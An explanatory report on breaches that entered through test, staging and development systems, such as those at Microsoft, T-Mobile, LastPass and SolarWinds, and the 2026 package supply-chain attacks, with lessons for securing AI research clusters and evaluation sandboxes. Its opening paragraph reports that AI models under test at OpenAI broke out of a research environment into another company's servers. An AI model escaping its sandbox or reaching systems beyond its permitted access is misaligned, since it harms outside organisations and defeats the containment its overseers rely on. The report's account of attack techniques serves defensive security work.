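# Security breaches through test, staging and development environments, and their lessons for AI labs

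## What are test, staging and development environments, and why do attackers use them?

A software company's *production environment* is the set of systems that serve real users and hold their data. A *non-production environment* is any separate system on which the company builds, tests, rehearses or studies software, such as a programmer's development machine, a test server or a laboratory network. Companies guard production more closely, and intruders have learned to enter through non-production environments instead, as they did at T-Mobile in 2021 and at Microsoft in 2023. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a research environment and into another company's servers, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes.

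A test server has little value to attackers in itself, since it may hold only unfinished features and made-up customer records. It becomes worth attacking when it is easier to break into than production and the two are still connected in some way.

### One change, from laptop to customers

Suppose an online shop with two programmers wants to accept gift vouchers. One programmer writes the code on her laptop, her *development environment*, where mistakes don't affect customers. When the code seems to work, she sends it to the repository, which stores every version of the program, and her colleague reviews the change. A *build system* then turns the source code into packaged software that can run. Build systems often hold powerful passwords and keys because they fetch private code and publish the result. The package goes next to a *test environment*, where automated scripts try valid, expired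 and misspelt vouchers, and then to a *staging environment*, a near-copy of *production*, the live system, where the programmers rehearse the release. Finally, they release the software to production, and customers can spend their vouchers.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the same journey in a reference model for secure development. The model has seven phases (plan, develop, build, test, release, deploy, operate), each with its own environment, and a change must pass checks called "control gates" to move from one phase to the next. During the build, tools scan for leaked passwords and cryptographically sign the finished package; at deployment, other tools verify that signature. Test environments are short-lived in this model: operations staff create one from scratch, run the tests, keep the logs and dismantle it. In contrast, somebody set up the lamp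 shop's staging server by hand for the voucher rehearsal, and it has been running ever since.

NIST's control on separate test environments, which myctrl.tools' *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments* reproduces, allows physical or logical separation, as long as activity in the test environment does not affect operations and operational information does not leak into the test environment by accident. A widely used checklist from the Center for Internet Security also requires companies to keep production and non-production systems apart. But the way compliance is measured can be crude. Controls Assessment Specification's *Separate Production and Non-Production Systems*, a guide to checking compliance, has the assessor count the production systems that have at least one non-production counterpart. The lamp shop would do well on that measure because its forgotten server would count as a non-production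 counterpart.

A test environment is only useful if it resembles production, but a template that copies production's settings can easily copy its passwords and network connections too. NIST tells operations staff to make test environments reflect production as closely as they can. For *Mitigating Configuration Differences Between Development and Production Environments*, Nazário, Bonifácio and Pinto (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners at 17 companies about how they manage this. Several create both environments from the same templates and change only a few parameters. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned consistency between environments, nine mentioned access restrictions between them, and three mentioned monitoring. The interviews were about configuration rather than security, so these counts reflect what the practitioners had in mind and don't measure how secure their environments were.

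### The vocabulary of a break-in

A *credential* proves identity to a system. It is usually a password for a person and a key or token for a program. *Multifactor authentication* requires further proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone does not open the account. Many companies rent computing from a cloud provider. Each company has a *tenant*, a separate area of the shared service with its own accounts. A company may have several tenants, including one just for testing, and an account in one tenant may have rights in another.

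In *lateral movement*, an intruder moves from the first system they entered to others connected to it. *Segmentation* hinders this by dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. *Least privilege* also hinders it, by giving each person or program only the access its task needs. *Outbound access* is a system's ability to open connections to other networks, including the internet, and an intruder can use it to download tools or send out data. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to keep the code inside it from affecting anything outside.

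Official guidance already applies most of these measures to non-production systems. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a NIST draft, suggests multifactor authentication for every development environment, segmentation of those environments from each other and from production, and no more internet access than the work requires. It also suggests regular audits of which environments accept each other's accounts. Under the framework, these are examples of good practice, and each organisation decides which fit its risks.

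### Four routes from a test system to real harm

The lamp shop's staging server has been on the public internet for two years without an update. An intruder finds it and takes control through a well-known flaw in its old web software. The intruder's next steps depend on what the programmers left on the server.

Suppose the programmers reused the live shop's cloud storage token when they set up the staging server, to save ten minutes. An intruder who finds the token in a settings file can use it from any computer to download the order archive from production storage. The shop can close this route by giving staging its own token, which production does not accept, and cancelling the old one. Multifactor authentication would not have helped, because the token belongs to a program and no person is there to enter a code. It might have helped if the programmers had reused an administrator's password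 instead.

An intruder has even less to do when staging holds copied data. To test vouchers on realistic orders, one of the lamp shop's programmers copied the customer table, with its names, addresses and purchases, to staging. The intruder can now take real data without touching production, and the harm to customers is the same. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* defines the preproduction environment as development, test and integration systems. It requires organisations to approve and document any use of live data there, and to protect those systems at the same level as the data. It also suggests using test or dummy data instead, which is easier. If the shop replaced the customer table with invented customers, staging would hold no real customer data to steal. Giving staging the full protection of production would also work, but the shop is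 unlikely to manage that, since it forgot the server for two years.

An attacker can also reach production through a network path. The shop's staging server and its order database sit on the same internal network, and the database accepts connections from any machine on that network without a password. The programmers thought this was safe because outsiders could not reach the database directly, but an attacker who has broken into the staging server can connect to it from there. Segmentation would close this path with a single change, a firewall rule that blocks every connection from staging to production.

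Missing network segmentation is hard to notice because applications work without it. In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the code of three applications, without the developers' deployment files, and had it write the configuration needed to run them. All three applications worked, one after a version fix, but the generated configurations consistently lacked network segmentation. Grynets and colleagues point out that code does not necessarily show whether a service needs a network barrier, or even whether an environment is meant for development or production. The experiment was small, but a person new to the applications who had only the code would face the same difficulty.

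The last route is through the shop's own releases. To save money, the programmers also build the software on the staging server. They package each new version there, add the live key for the payment service and copy the result to production. An intruder on that server can alter a few lines of the checkout code, which will reach customers when the shop's own staff install the next release. The intruder can also read the payment key. To close this route, the shop moves the build to a separate machine that staging can neither read nor change, and adds live keys only once staging can no longer access the package.

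Signatures partly help with this last problem. If production installs only packages signed by the build system, an intruder on staging cannot substitute a different one. But a signature only shows which machine produced a package, so an intruder who controls that machine can produce altered packages with valid signatures. This is why Booth and colleagues also suggest that a code's owner review every change others make to it, and that only authorised people, tools and services have access to the code.

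Each of these changes leaves the other three routes open. The firewall rule doesn't protect a customer table that is already on the exposed side of it, or block a token that works from anywhere on the internet. Dummy data doesn't protect anyone from tampered checkout code. Even switching off the staging server doesn't stop an intruder from using a token they have already copied, because it stays valid until somebody cancels it.

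### Why a research cluster is different

Like other organizations, AI labs have web servers and staging servers, but they also have *research clusters*, the pools of machines on which they train and test models. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) describes how such clusters work in scientific computing generally, including AI training. A cluster connects anywhere from a few computers to tens of thousands, called compute nodes, over very fast networks so that they can work on one problem together. It also has shared storage for very large data sets, entry points where users log in, and a management area from which administrators run the cluster.

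A research cluster counts as non-production because it does not serve customers, but it can still hold valuable material, including sensitive research data, personal information and intellectual property. For an AI lab, that intellectual property includes its models.

The lamp shop's test server also runs unreviewed code now and then, but that code is meant for release. A colleague reads the voucher code before it is released, and the company can run its other checks before then too. Most research code is not meant for release. A researcher writes an experiment, runs it, changes it and runs it again, and the machine's purpose is to run code that nobody has reviewed. Guo and colleagues note that users of these systems regularly modify and recompile their own software, and that experiments often rely on software and configurations that nobody maintains or has vetted well.

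Computing clusters are also hard to secure because of their hardware and the priorities of the people who run and use them. Operators buy these systems for speed and devote few resources to security tools, and users may value security only when it does not slow their work. Several users share the same nodes, and some of the fast connections let one machine read another's memory directly, which can bypass protections in the operating system. In some configurations, full control of one compute node gives full control of every system in the cluster, so the cluster has no effective segmentation.

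Unlike older scientific clusters, an AI lab's cluster executes commands that a model chooses during an *evaluation run*, which is one attempt by the model at a test task. Staff cannot review these commands beforehand, because they do not exist until the run has started. The commands are *untrusted model actions* if nobody has established that the model behaves safely. OpenAI's sandboxes for these actions are virtual machines, rented by the run and isolated from one another. They are used for tasks as different as editing a presentation and attacking a practice target.

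A model in this kind of sandbox needs tools to do its task. Before the July incident, according to OpenAI's technical report on it, each run got its own container, an isolated space holding a program and the files it needs. The container had a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and the means to install software packages. Separate controls determined what it could reach over the network. These varied with the work, as the designers meant some runs to have no internet access, while others needed limited browsing or package downloads. The containers fetched packages from an internal service to avoid direct contact with public download sites.

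Outbound access therefore matters more for an AI lab than for the lamp shop. The shop's four routes all lead from its test system to its own customers and data. A research system with internet access also has a network path to other organizations' production systems, and a firewall between the lab's research and its own products does not block that path.

### Which cases count

In this report, a breach counts as entry through a non-production system only if a regulator, a court, an official review or the affected organisation has traced its origin to one. Other accounts of how an intruder got in are often guesses. The intruder may boast, security firms reconstruct events from partial evidence, and news stories repeat both. The July 2026 incident qualifies because OpenAI itself traced the breach to a non-production system.

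The affected organisation is the most self-interested of these sources. It has a reason to call a breached machine "only a test system", because that makes the breach sound small. Its account is good evidence of where the intruder entered, but much weaker evidence that nothing important was lost.

Many organisations never publish how an intruder entered, so the cases that meet this rule are ones that somebody investigated or admitted, and they probably lean towards large companies and serious harm. They can show how these breaches happen, but not how often. Some relevant events don't meet the rule, such as a test server that researchers found open to the internet with no sign that anyone had abused it, or a theft whose starting point is still disputed. This report labels any such cases it includes.

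## How does an intruder get from a test system to real data?

The lamp shop's staging server was dangerous because it was connected to the live shop. Intruders have used similar connections at much larger companies. At Microsoft, they exploited an old test application that still had rights over staff email. At T-Mobile, an intruder moved from a laboratory to backups of customer databases by guessing one password after another. Stack Overflow had a smaller breach through a bug in unreleased software, and Patreon had one through a copied database.

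### Microsoft: an old application with too many rights

In late November 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard began trying passwords on Microsoft accounts. The US and UK governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. It used a *password spray*, in which an attacker tries a few very common passwords on many accounts. This avoids lockouts, because a service that locks an account after ten wrong passwords will not react to one or two. According to Microsoft's technical account of the breach, the group also targeted a limited number of accounts and made few attempts on them to avoid detection. It sent its traffic through home internet connections, so the logins seemed to come from ordinary households and the addresses kept changing.

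One guess opened an account in an old test tenant. The account did not have multifactor authentication, so the password was enough.

The tenant should have held little besides test data, but the group used it to find and take over an old test application that had elevated rights in Microsoft's corporate environment, which includes employees' email.

An application here is a program with its own identity in a cloud service. Under OAuth, the open standard involved, someone with enough authority approves a list of permissions for the program, such as reading mail. The program can then log in with its own key, rather than a person's password, and use those permissions.

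These permissions can easily remain in force after the test that needed them ends. Suppose the lamp shop wants to check that its voucher emails arrive. A programmer registers a program in the shop's test tenant, and an administrator allows it to read and send mail in the main tenant, where the staff have their real mailboxes. The test takes an afternoon, but the approval has no end date. It belongs to the program, so it stays in force when the programmer leaves and the shop closes her account. Nobody has a reason to think about the program once the test is over. Two years later, an intruder who takes over the test tenant can issue the program a new key and read the staff's mail.

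Midnight Blizzard's method was more elaborate. The group created new applications and a new user account, which it used to approve those applications in the corporate environment. It then used the old test application to give the new ones a role called "full_access_as_app", which allows access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The old application could therefore grant powerful permissions to other programs. That is close to what an administrator can do, and a test is unlikely to have needed it.

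The new applications also made the group harder to remove. Microsoft pointed out that intruders who control OAuth applications can keep using them after losing the account they started with. Resetting the guessed password would therefore probably not have cut off the group's access to the mailboxes.

Midnight Blizzard read the email of senior executives and of staff in cybersecurity, legal and other departments, and took some messages and attached documents. At first the group was looking for what Microsoft knew about it. Microsoft's security team detected the attack on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. The investigators traced it through audit logs and records of how programs used the email system. According to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the company removed the group's access to the mailboxes on about 13 January.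 Microsoft disclosed the breach on 19 January, in that filing and in a public post.

In the post, Microsoft (2024) wrote that it had no evidence so far that the group had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. Seven weeks later, on 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get into other systems, and had reached some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained passwords or other secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, and the company was contacting those customers. The group had also increased some parts of its attack, such as password spraying, by as much as tenfold between January and February. Microsoft still had no evidence that the group had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

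Closing the mailboxes in January did not end the breach, because the stolen passwords, like the lamp shop's copied token, worked until somebody changed them. Microsoft's amended filing, *Form 8-K/A* (2024), described the attack as continuing and warned that further unauthorised access might occur. It also reported no material effect on the company's operations. Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024), an Associated Press report, said Microsoft was still trying to evict the intruders.

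The stolen mail included correspondence between Microsoft and US federal civilian agencies, so the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees those agencies' computer security, issued an emergency directive. *ED 24-02* (2024) called the theft "a grave and unacceptable risk" and required every affected agency to find out what the stolen messages contained and assess the damage by 30 April. Agencies whose passwords or keys appeared in the emails had to replace them, search their logs for misuse and deactivate any associated applications they no longer needed. Microsoft might have prevented the theft if it had deactivated its old test application.

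CISA made the directive public on 11 April, three days after the agencies' first status reports were due (CISA, 2024). It closed the directive in January 2026, one of ten that TechRadar's *10 emergency directives retired as CISA declares them redundant* lists.

In its public accounts from early 2024, Microsoft did not explain the most important point, which is how a test application came to have such rights in the corporate environment. It did not say who approved those rights, what they were for, how long the application had held them, or how control of one test account led to control of the application. It gave the number of mailboxes only as "a very small percentage" of its corporate accounts and did not identify the source code the group reached.

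Microsoft did explain the missing multifactor authentication, writing that company policy would require it if the same team set up the tenant today. That policy addresses the guessed password but not the application. Microsoft's advice to customers in the same technical account comes closer to addressing the application. It told them to review which people and programs hold powerful permissions, and to look hardest at any that nobody recognises or uses. It also recommended limiting a program that needs mail to the particular mailboxes it needs. Microsoft has since removed unused tenants and applications from its own systems on a large scale. A US government board reviewed a separate intrusion into Microsoft-hosted email that happened earlier in 2023, but the technical history of this one still depends on Microsoft's own account.

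### T-Mobile: from one laboratory to the next

The intruder at T-Mobile, a US mobile carrier, took data about far more people. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, described the route in a *consent decree*, a settlement that binds a company without a ruling on whether it broke the law (*In the Matter of T-Mobile US, Inc*, 2024). The intruder appears to have spent months studying T-Mobile's systems before getting in. The intruder then reached a T-Mobile laboratory environment by impersonating a legitimate connection to a piece of telecommunications equipment linked to the laboratory.

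From there the intruder guessed the passwords of some servers and moved to other parts of the network, including a second laboratory. There the intruder scanned for more machines and sprayed more passwords to get into environments that held database backups. Two weeks after the breach came to light, Mike Sievert, then T-Mobile's chief executive, wrote in *The Cyberattack Against T‑Mobile and Our Customers* (2021) that the intruder had entered the company's testing environments and then used "brute force attacks and other methods" to reach servers with customer data.

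Neither account makes clear whether the backups were in production. Where they were kept made no difference to the people whose data the intruder took, as with the lamp shop's copied customer table.

Washington State sued T-Mobile over the breach in January 2025, and its allegations suggest why the guessing worked so well. The state Attorney General's Office alleges that T-Mobile used obvious passwords to protect some accounts, including ones with access to sensitive customer data. According to Tech.co's *T-Mobile Sued for Data Breach by State of Washington*, the complaint also alleges that T-Mobile accepted the connection from the intruder's outside address and did not limit login attempts. If the state is right, the intruder did not have to guess slowly to avoid locking accounts, as Midnight Blizzard did.

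How long the intruder was inside is also partly an allegation. The state dates the breach from March 2021 to 12 August, about five months, and claims that T-Mobile learned of it only when an anonymous outsider reported that the data was for sale. The FCC confirms that T-Mobile became aware of a possible attack on 12 August but gives no date of entry. It says the intruder spent months on reconnaissance before getting in, so the state's five months may include some of that time. T-Mobile confirmed the attack on 15 August and announced it the next day. The last trace of the intruder dates from 13 August, but the company kept closing off access until 8 October by changing passwords, adding firewall rules and disconnecting equipment.

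The intruder obtained the names, addresses, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and driver's licence numbers of 7.8 million current customers and about 40 million former and prospective ones. The FCC also lists 1.9 million people whose names, dates of birth and ID numbers were taken, and 6.1 million whose names, dates of birth and, in many cases, addresses were taken. The data included some customers' account PINs but no payment card details. The four groups total about 56 million people. The usual figure of 76.6 million is the number of people counted as affected in a class-action settlement, and Washington State puts the number above 79 million. The FCC does not reconcile these totals.

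Under the decree, T-Mobile agreed to pay a civil penalty of $15.75 million and to spend another $15.75 million on security over two years. Both sums cover four breaches between 2021 and 2023. Three of them did not begin in a laboratory and had different causes, such as stolen staff logins and a badly configured data service. Even if the whole penalty counted towards the 2021 breach, it would come to about 21 cents for each of the 76.6 million people affected. SecurityWeek's *Washington Attorney General Sues T-Mobile Over 2021 Data Breach* reports that the company also agreed to pay $350 million to settle private lawsuits. The FCC expected the required security improvements to cost T-Mobile roughly ten times the penalty.

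The decree is good evidence of how the intruder moved, but it does not establish that T-Mobile was legally at fault. The two sides recorded that they disagreed about whether the company's security had violated any standard or regulation that applied at the time, and they agreed that the decree was not a finding either way. According to Law360's *Wash AG Fights T-Mobile's Bid To Undo Data Breach Ruling*, a judge in the Washington case later found T-Mobile liable for more than 722,000 violations of the state's breach-notification law over what it told customers after the breach, and in September 2026 the state was opposing the company's request that the judge reconsider.

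The decree requires T-Mobile to take reasonable steps to separate non-production systems from production, for example with firewalls, so that an intruder is less likely to move between the two. If it uses firewalls, it must scan them regularly for weaknesses. If a non-production environment needs an internet connection, T-Mobile must monitor it for intruders. The company may use protected customer information in non-production environments for an extended period only with extra safeguards, and may not keep it there permanently. These duties run for three years, until September 2027.

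As worded, the last of these rules, against permanent storage in test systems, covers only *customer proprietary network information*, a legal category that includes which services a customer has, how they use them and what appears on their bills. Only a very small share of the people affected in 2021 lost data of that kind. The rule does not cover Social Security numbers and birth dates, whose exposure caused most of the harm. T-Mobile could comply with it and still leave a copied table of Social Security numbers in a laboratory, as long as the table held no service or billing records.

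### Stack Overflow and Patreon: a shared bug and a copied database

On 5 May 2019, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, installed a new build of its website on its development tier, the servers where staff try out changes. The build contained a bug that let an attacker log in to the development tier and gain greater access on the live site, according to Stack Overflow's *Update to Security Incident [May 17, 2019]* (2019). The company caught the intruder within a week.

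The company said at the time that the intruder only explored for six days. On 11 May, the intruder changed the system to give themselves privileged access to production. Staff quickly noticed, cut off the intruder's access across the network and began investigating.

Development servers exist to run code that may be wrong, so the bug itself is less surprising than how far it reached. If the development and production tiers had been fully separate, it would have exposed only the development site. Stack Overflow did not explain what the tiers had in common. They may have shared accounts, or permissions may have carried over from one tier to the other.

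The damage to users seems to have been small. Stack Overflow found no sign that the intruder had copied the main user database, but some of the intruder's requests could have returned names, email addresses or IP addresses. The company first estimated that this affected about 250 people, and later notified 184. It also found no evidence that the intruder had reached its paid products for businesses, which ran on separate servers and networks. That is some evidence that separating the systems worked, though the intruder may never have tried to reach those products. Stack Overflow still replaced its keys and reset company passwords, which was sensible because the intruder had had access for six days.

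On 28 September 2015 an intruder got into a debug version of the website of Patreon, where fans pay artists and writers a regular sum. This version, a copy that programmers use to find faults, was open to the public. The development server behind it held a snapshot of the production database, so the intruder did not need to reach production to find real data. Jack Conte, the chief executive, explained this in a notice to users, which Ultima Codex's *Important Security Notice from Patreon* (2015) reproduces in full.

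Patreon lost its users' data even though, by its own account, its production servers were untouched. According to Conte's notice, the development server held no private keys for logging in to other servers, and Patreon found no unauthorised logins in its production records.

Some protections were part of the data, so the copy had them too. Patreon stored passwords only as *hashes*, the results of a one-way calculation, so the intruder could not simply read them. Names, email addresses and posts had no such protection. Have I Been Pwned's *Patreon Data Breach*, an entry in a public catalogue of leaked data, lists more than 16 gigabytes of released files, with over 2.3 million email addresses and millions of private messages. Conte's early notice had not mentioned private messages, and as with Microsoft's first post, the loss turned out to be larger than described.

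Patreon had also been warned about a debugging tool on its site that was open to the internet and could let a visitor run code on the server. Detectify, a security company, reported the problem on 23 September, five days before the break-in, and Patreon replied that it knew and was working on it, according to Detectify's *How Patreon got hacked*. Detectify believed the intruder used this tool, but Patreon confirmed only that the intruder got in through the public debug version. After the breach, Patreon shut the server down and moved all its non-production servers behind its firewall.

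### Which missing control mattered most?

In each case the company could have blocked either the entry or the link to real data, and blocking the link would have given more lasting protection. Multifactor authentication would probably have stopped Midnight Blizzard from getting in with a guessed password. But the old application would have kept its rights, and an intruder who found another way into the test tenant could have used them. Without those rights, the guessed password would have given access to the test tenant but, as far as anyone has shown, nothing beyond it.

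T-Mobile's case is less clear-cut, because the intruder needed both weak passwords and open network paths. Stronger passwords would have slowed the intruder at several points. Network segmentation seems more important, since a firewall between the laboratories and the backups would have blocked password guesses however weak the passwords were. The FCC does not describe which firewalls T-Mobile had in 2021, so this judgement is based only on the intruder's route.

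Stack Overflow lacked a barrier to keep a development bug from affecting permissions in production. Patreon could have put its server behind a firewall sooner, but using fake user data instead of real data would have made even a public server fairly harmless to its customers.

A company still has good reason to start with the entry points. It can require multifactor authentication on every test account without knowing what each account connects to, but it has to find a link before it can cut it. Microsoft, for example, would have had to find that one old application first. Multifactor authentication is therefore quicker, and a company needs it while it looks for forgotten links. However, it would not have prevented the breaches through Stack Overflow's bug or a web page that Patreon had left open to everyone.

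The last column of the table below follows this reasoning. The figures for Stack Overflow are those the company gave in May 2019.

| Case | Entry point | Link to production or real data | Time undetected | Harm | Missing control that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Guessed password on an old test tenant account | Old test application with rights in the corporate environment | Six to seven weeks | Theft of executives' and other staff's email, including some customers' secrets; later access to source code and internal systems | Least privilege: removing the application's rights after its test |
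| T-Mobile, 2021 | Laboratory environment, through telecommunications equipment | Network paths and guessed passwords, leading to database backups | Up to five months, on Washington State's allegation | Personal data of 76.6 million people | Segmentation between the laboratories and customer data |
| Stack Overflow, 2019 | Bug in a build on the development tier | The same bug gave greater access on the live site | Six days | Possible exposure of names, email addresses or IP addresses of 184 users | Production permissions that a development bug cannot affect |
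| Patreon, 2015 | Debug version of the website, open to the public | Copy of the production database on the development server | A few days at most after the confirmed access | Publication of 2.3 million email addresses, private messages and other data | Invented data instead of a production copy |

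## How does a break-in among developers reach a company's customers?

Intruders stole Patreon's user data from a development server that held a copy of it. Many companies keep customer data out of development, but an intruder there can still harm customers. The intruder can learn from source code how the company's other systems fit together, and programmers often leave passwords and keys in the code. An intruder who controls the build process can also change the software that customers install.

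Password manager company LastPass lost copies of its customers' encrypted passwords in 2022 after an intruder stole code and keys from its developers. At SolarWinds, attackers altered the product itself. In 2026, attackers targeted widely used free software packages, affecting companies including OpenAI and Mistral.

### LastPass: keys from two computers

LastPass customers keep their passwords in a vault, which their own device encrypts with a master password. LastPass stores the encrypted vault but never receives the master password. The most detailed account of the breach is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company.

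On 11 August 2022 an automatic alert showed that someone had used a LastPass developer's account to try commands the account had no permission for. An intruder had taken over the developer's company laptop, and gained access to the development environment after the developer logged in and passed multifactor authentication. Investigators never found out how the intruder got into the laptop, partly because the intruder had covered their tracks and partly because a scheduled operating system upgrade coincided with the attack.

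The intruder took 14 of about 200 source code repositories, along with documents on how the development environment worked. None of this was customer data, but the code contained company credentials, including one for the backups of the customer database.

LastPass kept those backups in Amazon's cloud storage. To read them, an intruder needed an access key to open the storage, an encryption key to decrypt the contents, and a third key to decrypt the encryption key, which LastPass stored in encrypted form. The stolen code contained the encryption key, still encrypted. Only four senior employees had the third key, and they kept it in their own LastPass vaults at work.

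The company rebuilt its development environment over six weeks. It replaced the credentials that the intruder could have read directly, and between 16 and 18 August it replaced the access keys. It left the encryption key in use because it believed the stolen copy was useless without the decryption key.

By then, an intruder was already trying to get the decryption key. LastPass says the first stage ended on 12 August, according to TechSpot's *LastPass says employee's home computer was hacked to steal a decrypted vault*, and the second stage began the same day. The intruder broke into the home computer of one of the four employees, an engineer, through a known flaw in an outdated version of Plex, a media streaming program. The intruder then installed a *keylogger*, which records what a person types, and captured the engineer's master password. The engineer also opened their work vault on this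 computer, and had linked their work and personal accounts so that one master password opened both. The intruder got past multifactor authentication with a stolen cookie, a small file that marked the computer as trusted.

The work vault held the decryption key and an access key. Replacing the access keys that week had not helped, presumably because the engineer's vault held the new ones too. According to Amazon's logs, the intruder copied the backups between 19 August and 22 September.

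Amazon's monitoring raised two more alerts, on 15 and 22 October, when the intruder tried something unusual with the cloud account. LastPass sent the first to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff at GoTo, a sister company, and it was unclear who should investigate. The LastPass security team did not learn of the alerts until 2 November. A faster response would have removed the intruder sooner, but the intruder had already taken the backups.

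LastPass (2023) wrote in its report on the breach that the intruder had used information from the first incident to help choose targets for the second. The ICO notes that nobody has shown that the same person or group carried out both. But if there were two groups, they must have shared what they stole, because according to the ICO neither theft alone was enough to read the backups.

### What LastPass told its customers

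On 25 August 2022, LastPass announced that someone had taken source code and technical information. On 15 September its chief executive, Karim Toubba, wrote that there was "no evidence that this incident involved any access to customer data" or to encrypted vaults.

This was true of the first stage, and the ICO later reached the same conclusion. But when Toubba wrote it, the intruder had been copying customer backups for almost four weeks, and continued for another week. LastPass did not know about the copying, but it knew that the stolen code contained an encrypted key to those backups. Customers could not have guessed this from either statement. They would have learned more about their risk if LastPass had said what the stolen keys gave access to and which of them it had replaced.

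The company had also declared the first incident closed. It told customers on 30 November that an intruder had reached some of their information, and told them on 22 December that the information included copies of their vaults.

LastPass also reported in 2023 that neither incident involved unauthorised access to production systems, and that the intruder reached "non-production development and backup storage environments". This is accurate but easy to misread, because the backup storage held copies of every customer's vault.

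In the UK alone, the intruder obtained the email addresses of about 1.6 million people and the vault data of about 1.2 million. The passwords and notes in the vaults were encrypted, but the website addresses were not, so the intruder could see where each customer had accounts.

An attacker with a copy of a vault can guess its master password indefinitely, and LastPass cannot lock them out. The ICO found no evidence that anyone had read the encrypted contents. However, ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* reports that ZachXBT, an independent cryptocurrency investigator, found that hackers stole $12.38 million from LastPass users over two days in December 2024. Thieves can get the keys to cryptocurrency wallets in other ways, so the link between these thefts and the copied vaults is plausible but unproven.

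The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283, less than half of what it had first proposed and about 75 pence for each UK customer affected. It based the fine on two practices from the second stage: letting employees open their work vaults on personal computers, and letting them link those vaults to personal accounts. The ICO did not penalise the company for keeping a backup key in its source code.

### SolarWinds: a file swapped during the build

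The LastPass intruder used developers' secrets to reach data, but the SolarWinds attackers wanted to alter SolarWinds' software so that customers would install the attackers' code. SolarWinds makes Orion, a set of tools that many large companies and US federal agencies used to manage their networks. The attackers entered the company's development environment on 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021), and soon began testing whether they could insert code into Orion without anyone noticing.

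For the real attack, they installed a program called Sunspot on a build server. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, explains how it worked in a technical analysis titled *SUNSPOT*. Every second, Sunspot checked whether the server was running the tool that turns source code into finished software. If the tool was building Orion, Sunspot replaced one source file with a version containing a *backdoor*, a hidden way in. The tool then built Orion with the backdoor included, and Sunspot put the original file back afterwards.

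The attackers took care not to break the build, because an error would have made the developers investigate. Before replacing the file, Sunspot checked that it was exactly the version the attackers had prepared for. They also switched off compiler warnings around the lines they had added.

A colleague reviewing the code in the repository would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious version existed only on the build server and only during the build. Code signing did not help either, because SolarWinds signed the finished product after the backdoor was in it. The signature was therefore genuine, and customers' computers accepted the update.

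SolarWinds told investors in December 2020 that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. An early estimate in SecurityWeek was that a few hundred of them had received further malware, and in February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as victims of follow-up attacks. By that count, the attackers went further with fewer than one in a hundred of the customers they could have entered, but the other customers still had to find out whether they had been attacked further.

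The attack became public in December 2020, fifteen months after the attackers first got in. SC Media reported that SolarWinds later acknowledged two customer support inquiries that seemed in hindsight related to the attack. The company might therefore have been able to find the backdoor earlier.

### Axios and TanStack: two attacks that reached OpenAI

While the SolarWinds attackers spent months inside one company, attackers in 2026 reached many companies within hours by tampering with *packages*, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from public registries. The main registries are npm for the language JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Developers' laptops and build systems install packages all the time and often hold keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which malware in one package steals keys from the developers who install it, and the attackers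 use those keys to tamper with the next package.

On 31 March 2026, attackers took over the npm account of a developer who maintains Axios, a popular JavaScript library for making web requests. They published two versions of the library containing a backdoor for Windows, macOS and Linux. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

OpenAI confirmed that one of its automated jobs had downloaded and run a malicious version of the Axios library. The job helped sign OpenAI's Mac apps and had access to the signing certificate. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news site Axios, explains that attackers with that certificate could have made fake apps that Apple's systems accepted as OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably had not obtained the certificate, partly because of when the malicious code ran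 and when the job loaded the certificate, according to the security company Penligent. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway.

Six weeks later, another attack reached OpenAI through TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They had not stolen a maintainer's password. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* notes that every maintainer used a second factor to log in and that the project had no permanent publishing key to steal. Its build system obtained a short-lived key for each release.

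The attackers therefore went through the build system. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and the project's systems may test the proposal automatically. TanStack ran some of these automated jobs with more access than a stranger's code should have. The attackers used them to plant files in a cache, where the build system keeps material to reuse later. When the real release job ran, it loaded the planted files, and the attackers' code took the publishing key from the job's memory. The malicious packages carried a valid record of their origin because TanStack's own build system had produced it. Like SolarWinds' signature, the record correctly identified the source of the software, even though the code was malicious.

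The malware spread through stolen credentials. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* reports more than 170 affected packages on npm and two on PyPI. Some belonged to the French AI company Mistral, which traced the problem to one developer's device (Mistral, 2026). The malicious versions of its packages stayed online for about three hours, and the npm versions did not work because they relied on a missing file. Mistral found no effect on its infrastructure.

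At OpenAI, the malware infected two employees' computers and took credentials from code repositories those employees could open. The repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, according to the company's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The company found no sign that anyone had misused the stolen credentials, altered its software or reached user data. It replaced the certificates, and Mac users had to update their apps by 12 June.

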